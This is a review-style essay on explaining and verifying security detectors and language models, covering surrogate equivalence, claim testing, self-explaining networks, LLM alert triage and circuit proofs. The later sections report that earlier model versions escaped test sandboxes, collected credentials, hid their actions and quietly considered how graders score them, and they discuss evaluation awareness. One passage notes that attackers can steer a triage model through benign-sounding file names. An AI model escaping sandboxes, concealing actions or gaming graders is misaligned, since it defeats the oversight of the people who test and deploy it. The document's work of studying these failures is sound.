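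Even true explanations can mislead if someone chooses which ones to show. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a bank that rejects a woman's loan application and tells her she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. The bank had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given her the one about gender.

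Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's own criterion. They found cherry-picking hard to detect even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary software settings changed the quality of explanations more than cherry-picking did. A provider can also see the explanations before announcing a criterion that favours the preferred one. Checking each explanation against the model would not help, since each is true. An equivalent surrogate avoids the problem if the auditor receives all of it, because it describes every verdict.

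### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

A designer who wants to show that a detector has a fault needs only one example. In the CTU-13 tutorial, changing only the start time of one flow reversed the verdict, which proved that the detector could base a verdict on the date. The idea for the test came from SHAP, but the proof would hold even if SHAP had been wrong about everything else.

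The explanation alone would not have been enough. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods sometimes highlight a spurious signal that the model ignores, so a designer has to confirm each suspected fault by running the model. Once a fault is confirmed, the conclusion no longer depends on the quality of the explanation. The argument for equivalence therefore does not apply to finding faults, which is what security researchers mostly use explanations for.

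A clean result is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the inspection would have found a fault if there had been one. Suppose that half of all detectors of some kind rely on a spurious feature, and that designers check every suspected fault and rule out false alarms.

| Share of faults that inspection finds | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% |
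| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

With a 40% success rate, for example, inspecting 100 detectors would find 20 of the 50 faults, and 30 of the 80 detectors that passed (38%) would still be faulty. The designer seldom knows which row applies. Even for images, Adebayo and colleagues and Cardozo and colleagues reached different conclusions about unsuspected faults. Both teams planted the faults themselves, so their success rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident in network traffic.

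The table also treats faults as accidents. An attacker looks for faults that the inspection missed, so a remaining fault is more likely to matter than its rarity in ordinary traffic suggests. A designer needs a proof to claim that a detector has no faults of a given kind, and that proof might require equivalence.

### Testing each claim on the model

A designer could also split an explanation into separate claims and test each one by running the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this in a system called FAX. A large language model writes an explanation of another model, here called the target, and then checks it:

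1. The language model runs tools such as SHAP on the target and drafts an explanation.
2. It divides the draft into claims and notes the evidence for each.
3. If a claim rests only on an unreliable tool or on general knowledge, it plans up to three tests whose results the claim predicts.
4. It runs the target on edited inputs and marks each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive.
5. It rewrites the explanation, removing or correcting refuted claims and leaving out or qualifying inconclusive ones.

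Suppose the draft claims that a game-playing policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron. If the policy still makes the pickaxe after FAX removes the iron from the scene, the claim fails.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three policies for the survival game Crafter, using 41 questions about their behaviour. They had trained one policy to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain them. The language model that FAX used also evaluated each explanation by writing five predictions of what the policy would do in an edited scene. The researchers then ran the policy to see which predictions were right.

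| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| FAX | 46% |
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 20% |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 18% |
| FAX without verification | 17% |
| Language model with no tools | 14% |

Asking the language model to reflect on its draft barely helped, so the improvement seems to come from running the target. Kim and colleagues did not test the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims, so some of the gain might come from the additional information. Verification also increased the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used per question from 14,900 to 38,700. More than half of the predictions were still wrong, but this doesn't show that more than half of the statements in the explanations were false, because the evaluator may have drawn bad predictions from true statements.

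FAX had no such advantage on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. It scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50, but a language model with no tools scored 0.74. The language model could apparently guess how a sensible classifier would behave without knowing anything about this one. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature and retrained the classifiers, FAX scored 0.71 and the language model without tools did worse. (The paper gives its new score as both 0.60 and 0.68.)

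The argument for equivalence does not apply when the designer tests claims in this way, because the designer uses the explainer only to choose what to test and takes the evidence from the detector's own outputs. But this evidence covers only the inputs the designer ran. If FAX tested the claim "the source port never affects the verdict" only on short flows, it would mark the claim as corroborated even for the two-tree detector, whose verdicts on longer flows depend on the port.

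Tests can also reject a claim that is partly right. When an unsigned file is packed and has network functions, either feature is enough for the malware tree to classify it as malicious, so changing one feature at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Jacobs and colleagues ran into the same problem with the three bytes of VPN traffic. To detect this redundancy, a designer has to change features in groups, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature.

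Kim and colleagues themselves warn that "verified" does not mean globally correct. Claim-by-claim testing is good for removing false statements from the explanation of one alert, but it cannot show that a detector has a property on every input unless there are few enough possible inputs to test them all.

### Properties that need less than equivalence

Some claims about every input can also be verified without equivalence. But a surrogate that is not equivalent to the detector always has at least one property that the detector lacks. If a surrogate *h* and a detector *g* differ on an input *x₀*, the statement "the verdict on *x₀* is *h(x₀)*" is true of the surrogate and false of the detector. If the two are equivalent, they share every property that depends only on verdicts.

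A designer therefore needs equivalence to transfer every conclusion from the surrogate to the detector, but transferring one particular conclusion requires only a relation that preserves it, and several relations weaker than equivalence may do so.

| Claim about the detector | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing the source port can change the verdict | Two runs of the detector with different verdicts |
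| It disagrees with a surrogate on less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic | 2,996 random flows without a mismatch (95% confidence) |
| It never flags a flow of fewer than five packets | An over-approximation that allows only "benign" for these flows |
| Changing the source port never changes the verdict | A proof about the detector itself, or about an equivalent surrogate |
| Its verdicts follow no pattern that an expert would reject | An equivalent surrogate that the expert can read in full |

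Over-approximations show that the second step of the argument is too strong. The surrogate does not have to agree with the detector, provided it allows every output the detector can produce and no output that breaks the rule. This works for claims that a detector catches attacks as well as for claims that it avoids false alarms. For example, to prove that a detector flags every flow to a known botnet server, the designer needs a surrogate that allows only "malicious" for those flows. The surrogate can be imprecise about all other traffic, but it has to be precise around the attacks, where the detector's behaviour may be most complicated.

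A designer can also leave out the surrogate and verify the detector directly, as Devos and colleagues do for tree ensembles. The designer then infers nothing from an explainer, so the argument for equivalence doesn't apply. Direct verification is no harder in general than proving equivalence. For instance, checking that a detector never raises an alert is the same as checking that it is equivalent to a tree with a single leaf labelled "benign". A solver that can prove a detector equivalent to a surrogate can probably check the source-port property on the detector too.

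The surrogate is still useful in two ways. Once a solver has proved equivalence, a designer can check many properties on the surrogate, which may be much faster than checking each one on the detector. An expert can also read the surrogate and notice a fault that direct verification would miss because nobody had thought to write it down as a property. Nadeem and colleagues recommend equivalence with this kind of reading in mind. For this purpose they are right, because someone who doesn't know what to look for cannot say in advance which properties the surrogate has to preserve.

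That purpose also requires a small surrogate, but an equivalent one is often large. For one medical dataset, Vidal and colleagues' smallest tree equivalent to a ten-tree forest had 890 leaves on average. TRUSTEE's tree for one intrusion detector had 899 nodes before pruning, although it was not equivalent to the detector. A program can search a tree of that size for violations of a stated property, but an expert cannot read it. Pruning makes the tree readable but breaks the equivalence. For many detectors, then, the designer has to choose between an equivalent surrogate and a readable one.

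When a small equivalent tree exists, there is little reason to keep the original detector, because the tree gives the same verdicts and is easier to check. The operator may still want the original's scores to rank alerts or move the threshold, since a tree that matches only the verdicts does not supply them.

### Interpretable models and their cost

Nadeem and colleagues prefer to train an interpretable model from the outset. If the detector is a small decision tree, the designer can read the model that will run on the network and doesn't need to check that a separate explanation agrees with it. Only 25.9% of the security studies they reviewed used interpretable models.

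Interpretable models still need checking. The nine-node tree in the CTU-13 tutorial relied on start time and source port, just as the black-box model did. A designer could see this directly in the tree, without wondering whether a SHAP explanation was accurate. Small changes to an input can also fool interpretable models, and an attacker who obtains a copy of the tree can read it as easily as the designer can.

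Giving up a black-box model also reduces accuracy. Nadeem and colleagues expected this loss to be smaller in security than in other fields, because attackers and spurious features make a black-box model's extra accuracy less dependable. In their own example, however, removing the two spurious features widened the accuracy gap between the tree and the boosting machine from 2.8 to 16.3 percentage points. Without them, the boosting machine beat guessing by 24.4 points and the tree by 8.1.

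A shortcut such as the date is easy for any model to learn. Once the shortcuts were gone, the models had to combine weaker evidence, and the boosting machine was better at this. Shortcuts could also explain other results in which simple models do as well as complex ones. For example, Subasi and colleagues' decision trees matched their neural networks on 5G traffic, and the suspicious feature Seq ranked near the top for both.

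We can't tell from one example how large the loss usually is. Nadeem and colleagues did not try to find the best small tree, and a somewhat larger one might have done better while remaining readable. Some of the boosting machine's advantage may also have come from other peculiarities of the dataset, such as its mostly benign remote desktop traffic, and would disappear on another network. They suggest using a black-box model as a benchmark when searching for a better interpretable one. In this case, the designer would try new features or a different kind of model until a readable detector came close to 74.4%, and then test both models on traffic from elsewhere.

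Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity* that decision trees become much harder to explain as they grow, which limits how large a tree can usefully be.

### XSEC, a detector that explains itself

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a neural network by building the explanation into it. Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC, which bases each verdict on an input's similarity to learned examples called prototypes. In their experiments, each class, such as "benign" or "malicious", had ten prototypes. XSEC classifies and explains an input in one pass:

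1. It applies a mask for each prototype. The mask keeps a few features of the input and sets the rest to zero.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns each masked input into a list of numbers.
3. XSEC scores how close each list is to the corresponding prototype.
4. A final layer adds up the scores, using learned weights, to give a probability for each class.
5. To explain the verdict, XSEC takes the highest-scoring prototypes of the chosen class, usually three, and adds up their masks in proportion to their scores. A feature's total is its importance.

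The table compares XSEC with the most accurate of four other types of neural network on each dataset.

| Task | XSEC accuracy | Best other network | XSEC false positives | False positives, best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% | 1.10% | 0.85% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% | 1.32% | 0.88% |
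| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 100.00% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

Shreekumar and colleagues call the loss minimal, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. For phishing, however, XSEC wrongly flagged more than twice as many legitimate websites, which would matter to anyone reviewing the alerts.

XSEC's design does guarantee that the verdict depends on the input only through the masked features. If the mask value for a feature is exactly zero on every input, that feature cannot affect any verdict, so a designer could prove the source-port property just by looking at the masks. Training only pushes the mask values towards zero or one, though, so the designer would first have to round them and check that the detector still worked.

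The importance scores carry no such guarantee. The verdict depends on the scores of all prototypes in all classes and on the final layer's weights, but the explanation uses only a few prototypes from the chosen class and leaves out the weights. For example, a simplified malware detector might have two prototypes per class and an explanation based on the top one. As in the first phase of XSEC's training, each class's total would be the sum of its own prototypes' scores minus half the sum of the other prototypes' scores.

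| Prototype | Features in its mask | Score | Score after changing network functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious 1 | Signature, packing | 3 | 3 |
| Malicious 2 | Network functions | 2 | About 0 |
| Benign 1 | File size | 3 | 3 |
| Benign 2 | File age | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for malicious** | | 5 − 2 = **3** | 3 − 2 = **1** |
| **Total for benign** | | 4 − 2.5 = **1.5** | 4 − 1.5 = **2.5** |

The file is classified as malicious by a score of 3 to 1.5, and the explanation includes only the signature and packing. Network functions have an importance of zero, but changing them switches the classification to benign. Using more prototypes in the explanation would make such cases rarer. Even then, a mask gives the same credit to every feature it keeps in full, whether or not the encoder uses it. The encoder is also a black box, and nobody can read a prototype directly because it is a list of numbers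 in the encoder's internal representation.

XSEC's explanations are therefore faithful by design only about which features the masks exclude. For the rest, Shreekumar and colleagues had to measure fidelity, as with any other explainer. In the first test they kept only the top features and randomised the others, in the second they copied the top features into an input from another class, and in the third they randomised only the top features. XSEC did best in the first test on three of the five datasets and was competitive in most others. In the third test, it did worse than Occlusion, an older method that alters features and measures how the output changes. All three tests create artificial inputs, so they have the weaknesses of other removal tests.

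XSEC also gives the same explanation for the same input every time, while LIME's top ten features overlapped by only 12% to 56% between runs. Repeatability makes the explanations easier to work with but not more accurate, since a fixed list of features would be just as repeatable. When Shreekumar and colleagues tried to change XSEC's explanations without changing its verdicts, the verdict stayed the same for 99.55% of websites. The similarity between the original and altered explanations was 0.754, far higher than LIME's 0.131, but they caution that an attack designed for XSEC might change its explanations more.

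Their case study shows why a designer still has to question what a self-explaining detector reveals. For one benign and one malicious network flow, XSEC ranked the minimum "time to live" among its top three features. Most benign flows in the dataset had a value of 31, and malicious flows often had higher values. LIME and SHAP ranked the feature between 8th and 31st when they explained a different model. Shreekumar and colleagues count XSEC's higher ranking in its favour, but the other model may have relied on the feature less.

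They acknowledge that the pattern is specific to this dataset. The same header field distinguished the simulated attackers in nPrintML's training data, and that detector failed on a real campus network. XSEC made the kind of mistakes a shortcut would cause. It passed a malicious flow in which the field was 31 and flagged a benign one in which it was 254. Its explanations pointed to the field in both cases, so a designer who read them sceptically could have removed the field, retrained the detector and tested it on another network.

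## Explanations of language models in security work

XSEC explains a verdict by listing features, while a language model, a neural network that generates text one token at a time, can produce an explanation in sentences. In 2026, security companies and researchers were using these models for work that analysts had done by hand.

One use of language models is alert triage, deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's attention. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) sends a language model one alert, the last 25 events behind it, and context such as the user's role and usual working hours. If the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 in another setup, the system closes the alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), one step classifies the alert, another challenges the classification, and a judge decides.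 A verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. The judge is asked for evidence that the activity is harmless, or that the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. A plausible but wrong explanation could therefore cause an alert about a real attack to be closed without anyone reading it.

Language models also analyse malware and look for vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* describes agents from Cisco that took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly simple malware sample. It also mentions XBOW, an automated penetration tester that ranked first in a community that rewards people for reporting software flaws. Anthropic uses its Mythos 5.1 model in Claude Security, a product for business customers.

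### A written reason is another output

Suppose a language model labels a file malicious and adds, "The file is packed and has no valid signature." The model generated both the label and this explanation by calculating probabilities for the next token from the text so far. No step translates the calculation behind the label into words. The model could have based the label on the file's name and still written the same explanation, because security reports usually give packing and missing signatures as reasons.

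A language model's written reasoning can influence the model's label only if the reasoning comes first, because the model then reads that reasoning when it chooses the label. Even then, the reasoning can leave out other things that affected the label.

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it labels a Windows alert. The model was 82.6% accurate, but the written reasoning made the label's probability a worse guide to whether the label was correct. This is perhaps because, once the model has written an argument for a label, it will output that label even if the argument is weak. CrowdStrike therefore trained a separate calibrator to estimate, from the reasoning, the chance that the label was correct. When an untrained model was used instead, recall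 at the high-confidence threshold fell to zero. Even a good calibrator does not show what the label depended on.

Attackers can also influence the reasons a model gives, because they write some of the text it reads, such as file names and commands. *Dynamic Reasoning* prompts the model to treat every field as data, never as an instruction. But an attacker can name a malicious program "nightly backup". This name suggests a harmless explanation the model could repeat, even though it isn't an instruction.

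A team can test a written explanation by changing the evidence it cites. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which concerns money-laundering alerts, proposes removing a piece of evidence and checking whether the decision changes as expected and whether the new explanation stops citing that evidence. Like FAX, this method tests the explanation's claims on the model.

### Testing cited evidence in control-system traffic

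In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on traffic in Modbus, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. They reduced each message in two public datasets to a few tokens: its direction, the type of command, the unit addressed, any error code, and ranges for its length and the time since the previous message. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) instructions and a few examples, and had it label each message "normal" or "critical", which included attacks and other safety-critical events.

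| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Critical messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| CIC | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| LeMay | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 100% |
| LeMay | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 99.9% | 100% |

The CIC results are not quite consistent. Kong and colleagues say that all detectors were tested on the same set, but LightGBM's accuracy, recall and F1 score together imply that about 20% of the messages were critical, while GPT-4o's imply about 41%. Kong and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's errors as mostly false alarms, although its recall and F1 score of 0.980 imply that nearly all were missed critical messages.

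The classifier's answer had three fields, with the label first and a one-sentence reason last, so the reason came too late to affect the label. In a second pass, GPT-4o received the message and its label, copied out the tokens that supported the label, and suggested one change that should reverse it. Kong and colleagues then ran the classifier again on altered messages:

- With only the cited tokens, a sufficiency test, the label stayed the same and confidence did not fall in 95.64% of cases.
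- Without the cited tokens, the label changed in 73.15% of cases.
- With the suggested change, the label changed in 23.43% of cases.

The cited tokens clearly mattered for critical messages, where removing them changed the label 95.27% of the time, compared with only 44.19% for normal messages. One reason may be that a message is normal because it lacks warning signs, and removing tokens doesn't add any. The weaker result for normal messages is a serious problem for automated triage, because a benign verdict closes the alert. In the last test, more than three-quarters of the changes GPT-4o suggested failed to reverse the label, which shows that it was also bad at predicting its own behaviour.

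Kong and colleagues did not compare the cited tokens with randomly chosen ones. Each message has so few tokens that a random selection would often include an important one, and the average fall in confidence grew from 0.084 when they removed one token to 0.200 when they removed three. A message with missing tokens is also not a real Modbus message. The tests covered the cited tokens but not the one-sentence reason, which an operator would probably read first.

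With so few tokens, a team could even test every possible message. There are 2 directions, at most 256 command types, 4 length ranges and 5 time ranges, so a site with 10 units and 10 error codes would have about a million combinations. At the study's price of $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand messages, labelling them all would cost between about $430 and $1,450. The team could then use the resulting table instead of GPT-4o. The table would match the detector on all of these messages, provided that GPT-4o always gave the same answer to the same message and OpenAI did not change the model.

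### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Most triage systems read free text, so no one can list every possible input. A team might instead want to look inside the model, but developers of closed models sell access without releasing the weights. The team could study an open model, whose weights are public, and assume that the closed one works similarly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open model a surrogate, although it is also a black box and nobody trained it to imitate the closed one.

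Their method starts with yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. For each question, they calculate the model's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours "yes":

*ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · v*

Here *z* is the list of numbers in the model's last layer, and *v* is a fixed direction that separates "yes" from "no". An outsider can calculate *ℓ* without seeing *z* or *v* if the developer reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Deleting a sentence from the passage changes *z* by *Δz*, and the sentence's attribution is the resulting change in the log-odds:

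*Δℓ = Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos θ*

The attribution therefore depends on how far the deletion moves the internal state and on the angle *θ* between that movement and *v*. Suppose deleting a sentence moves the state by 2 units in each of two models, and *v* has length 1 in both. If cos θ is 0.3 in the first model and −0.1 in the second, the attributions are 0.6 and −0.2. The sentence supports "yes" in the first model and "no" in the second, even though deleting it moves the state equally far in both.

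Chlenski and colleagues compared pairs of models by their log-odds (the observational measure), their attributions (the causal measure) and what happens inside them (the structural measures). They report agreement as r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table shows the median for 3,270 questions from the BoolQ dataset.

| What the measure compares | Type | All 11 models | Five open models |
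|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Observational | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Attributions of sentences | Causal | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Size of the internal change | Structural | Not available | 0.84 |
| Angle of the internal change | Structural | Not available | 0.20 |
| Attention to each sentence | Structural | Not available | 0.90 |

Attention determines how much information a model draws from each part of the text. The open models had very similar attention patterns, but those patterns explained almost none of the variation in attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.17. They conclude that models with matching predictions or mechanisms may still have different attributions.

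Much of the models' agreement on log-odds, however, comes from both giving the right answer. When the correct answer was "yes", median agreement was 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for attributions. When it was "no", the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. Within each group, the models still differed in which sentences affected their answers, but their confidence levels did not agree much better.

Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not predict which questions it would get right.

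A security team therefore should not trust an open model's explanation just because the open and closed models give the same verdicts. The team could measure how closely the two models' attributions agree by taking a sample of its own alerts, deleting events one at a time, and running both models. But this would already give it the closed model's attributions for the sample, so it would need the open model only for other alerts, where the agreement might not hold. The published figures cannot replace this check because none of the tests involved security data.

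Even this may be impossible with some of the leading models. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their developers do not reveal token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than the otherwise identical Fable. A team with access could delete an event from an alert and see whether the verdict changes, but a small shift that left the verdict unchanged would be harder to detect. The team could also train its own model. CrowdStrike found that a fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters did significantly better at triage than leading general-purpose models. A team that holds the weights can examine the model's internals directly, although it still has to work out what they mean.

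### Proving what a circuit does

Researchers with access to the weights have tried to prove claims about parts of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a smaller network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that together carry out a task.

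Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a short program as the explanation of a circuit. A solver then looks for a counterexample:

*Is there an input x in D for which circuit(x) ≠ program(x)?*

If no such input exists, the circuit and the program are equivalent on *D*. Somani first applied this to a model with about 8,000 parameters, trained to choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs, and the solver proved that the circuits chose correctly on all of them.

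The same approach failed on a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Somani looked for a circuit that chose the right bracket and found one that was correct on all 256 prompts used in the search, but on only 247 of 256 new prompts. A second search, using more prompts, produced a circuit that was correct on 255 of another 256. A third circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it barely narrowed down which parts of the model were needed for the task.

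Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check, this time for quotation marks. He removed a normalisation step that is hard to express as a logical formula, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' outputs. The final circuit has three connections, and the proof covers 1,280 prompts. On each prompt, the circuit chooses the right quotation mark and would still choose it if every number in its final internal state changed by up to 0.01.

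Somani acknowledges that checking the choices alone would not have required a solver, because a computer can run all 1,280 prompts. The proof about internal changes goes further because it covers infinitely many of them. But it applies to a circuit that Somani constructed, not one that the original network used. When he disabled the two attention heads he had originally selected, the network still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to do the task. A proof about one circuit in a triage model could likewise miss a fault elsewhere in the network that affects the same verdict.

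In a separate experiment, a program meant to explain a quote-tracking circuit matched the circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which they differed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one.

### Certificates for copied blocks

Andric (2025) applied *BlockCert* to larger models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion). BlockCert copies the weights of a block into a simpler format, runs the copy on recorded inputs, and measures how much its outputs differ from the original's. It records these differences in a certificate, along with digital fingerprints of the files, so that others can repeat the check.

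For the larger models, a block typically passes if at least 94% of its token outputs are within 0.01 of the original, so up to 6% can differ by more. The tokens whose prediction error changes by no more than 0.001 must also account for at least 90% of the model's total error. For TinyLlama, the main set of prompts contained only 90 tokens and a harder set contained 251. One block averaged 94.5% on the harder set but only about 91% on a prompt full of phrases related to safety, the kind of input a security team would care about.

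Andric also proved a theorem about how errors build up when copied blocks replace the originals:

*total error ≤ the sum over blocks of εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × L_last*

Here *εᵢ* is the largest error that block *i* introduces on any input, and each *L* is the most a later block can magnify a difference. The theorem is correct, and Andric checked it with the proof assistant Lean, but the certificates do not meet its conditions because they measure errors only on the recorded prompts. The theorem's limit on the total error is also far too loose to be useful. TinyLlama's first block had an error of about 0.002, and the smallest *L* calculated for any of five blocks was about 160,000. Passing through one such block would raise the limit to 320, while the largest error observed in the whole model was 2.13.

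| | Somani, small model | Somani, larger model | BlockCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 8,000 | About 124 million | Up to about 3 billion |
| Domain | 128 inputs per task | 1,280 prompts | A few recorded prompts |
| Error allowed | None in the choice between two tokens | None in the choice between two tokens | Up to 6% of outputs may differ by more than 0.01 |
| What the guarantee covers | Extracted circuits | A constructed circuit in a modified model | Copied blocks, on the recorded prompts |

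BlockCert's copies are also no easier to understand than the original blocks, because they contain the same weights. Andric presents the certificates as repeatable measurements rather than formal proofs. They could help a team confirm that a converted model still behaves like the original on chosen prompts, but they do not explain why the model reached a verdict. Neither method has produced a guarantee for a complete language model that a team might use for triage, where a single alert can include 25 events with up to 400 characters of text each.

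### Looking inside a model before release

Developers also examine their own models' internals for faults that tests of behaviour might miss. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. *Overview*, part of an outside summary of the card, reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from restricted test environments, collected login credentials and covered up their actions. The final version did these things far less often. *Section 4a*, another part of the summary, reports that analysis of the model's internals regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. The model also occasionally considered how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

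Anthropic used a similar check on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10 for several internal states, including awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more for this awareness meant that the tools had connected it to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for the earlier model Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

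The result matters because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in use. But the scores do not show that this happened. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The developer could test this by suppressing the internal signs of awareness, running the same scenarios again and comparing the model's actions. Without such a test, the 43% depends on a judge model's interpretation of the tools' output, and those tools have a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* notes that one family of them generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

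## Why cybersecurity rarely establishes equivalence

In a 2023 survey, Nadeem and colleagues judged that security researchers seldom prove that an explainer is equivalent to its model. The survey is the main evidence for this, but they did not count how often researchers had attempted such a proof.

### What the survey counted

Seven researchers collected the papers, and at least two examined each one. They reviewed more than 300 papers, most published since 2014, and chose 75 to classify.

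| What the paper does | Share |
|---|---|
| Helps users of a model, such as analysts | 58% |
| Verifies a model or an explanation | 22.3% |
| Uses an interpretable model | 25.9% |
| Tests explanations on users | 14% |

The 22.3% figure covers every kind of verification. A paper that ranks features with SHAP and looks for odd ones counts the same as a paper that proves a property. The figure also includes papers that check the explainer instead of the detector, such as by planting a backdoor to see whether a heat map reveals it. The share of papers that establish equivalence must be smaller, but Nadeem and colleagues don't estimate it.

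The 75 papers were chosen to represent each problem area, so the percentages describe that selection and not the whole field. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of papers (22.3% of 75 is 16.7), perhaps because some papers were counted more than once.

The survey's examples of equivalent surrogates are the automata from Weiss and colleagues and from Koul and colleagues. These come from outside security and lack a proof of equivalence. The claim that equivalence is rare therefore depends on the judgement of people who had read the literature closely.

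### Later security papers

Several later security papers come close to proving equivalence, but none of them proves that a separate surrogate matches a black-box detector on every input. A company could have such a proof and not have published it.

Measuring agreement on a sample remains common. *UNAD+* (2026) describes a system for detecting unknown network attacks that uses a random forest to refine its classifications. A decision tree trained to imitate the forest matched more than 99% of its outputs on each of two datasets, but even one mismatch would rule out equivalence. A solver could compare the two models on every input if the forest is small enough, although Vidal and Ferry note that the problem is NP-hard.

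Other researchers verify the detector itself, so they don't need a surrogate. *Case Study* (2024) applies formal verification to neural networks that detect malware and identify its family. Chen and colleagues took a similar approach with their spam detector.

*DeepWeave* (2026) combines a neural network with symbolic rules. Some rules can raise an alert by themselves, while others, called helper rules, need supporting evidence from the network. A helper rule is therefore only part of the reason for an alert. The precision of helper rules was between 0.59 and 0.97, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 for the rules that work alone, so the network's evidence can decide the verdict. The version that examines packets can also raise an alert from the network alone, which would leave an analyst with no rule to read. This never happened in the reported results, but an unfamiliar packet might trigger such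 an alert.

*IDSForge* comes closest to a certificate, because the rules that detect attacks also explain them. A neural network learns the rules, one from each benign flow, and Suricata then applies them without running the network. Many rules overlap, so a compiler reduces their number. It rewrites each feature's permitted range as two yes-or-no conditions:

*l ≤ x < u exactly when (x ≥ l) is true and (x ≥ u) is false*

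The compiler can then use Boolean minimisation, a standard way to shorten a logical formula without changing its meaning. Suppose two rules accept flows of 2 to 10 packets, one with at least 100 but fewer than 500 bytes and the other with at least 400 but fewer than 900 bytes. A single rule for 2 to 10 packets and at least 100 but fewer than 900 bytes accepts exactly the same flows as the two together. The paper proves that the short rule set is always equivalent to the long one, meaning that both accept the same flows.

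Rule extractors designed for security disagreed with the detectors they explained on up to 7.17% of flows. On a network that carries 10 million flows a day, that rate would mean about 717,000 disagreements.

The proof covers the rules but not the rest of the system. When Suricata applied the rules to replayed traffic, the F1 scores differed from the offline results by up to 2.11 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from how the live system calculates features.

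### What practitioners want from explanations

Researchers might try harder to prove equivalence if the people who buy and use detectors asked for it. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, recruiting them between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers, and the others included analysts, engineers, developers and researchers. Fourteen had used or designed machine learning tools for classifying security events.

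| Factor in choosing a tool | Practitioners who named it |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness (correct classifications in ordinary use) | 10 |
| Usability | 10 |
| Efficiency | 9 |
| Adaptability | 5 |
| Robustness against attacks on the classifier | 4 |

Participants' main complaint about machine learning was false alarms. They said they would abandon a tool that raised too many, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks, partly because they ran several tools and expected one to catch what another missed. Proving that a surrogate is equivalent to the model does not by itself reduce false alarms.

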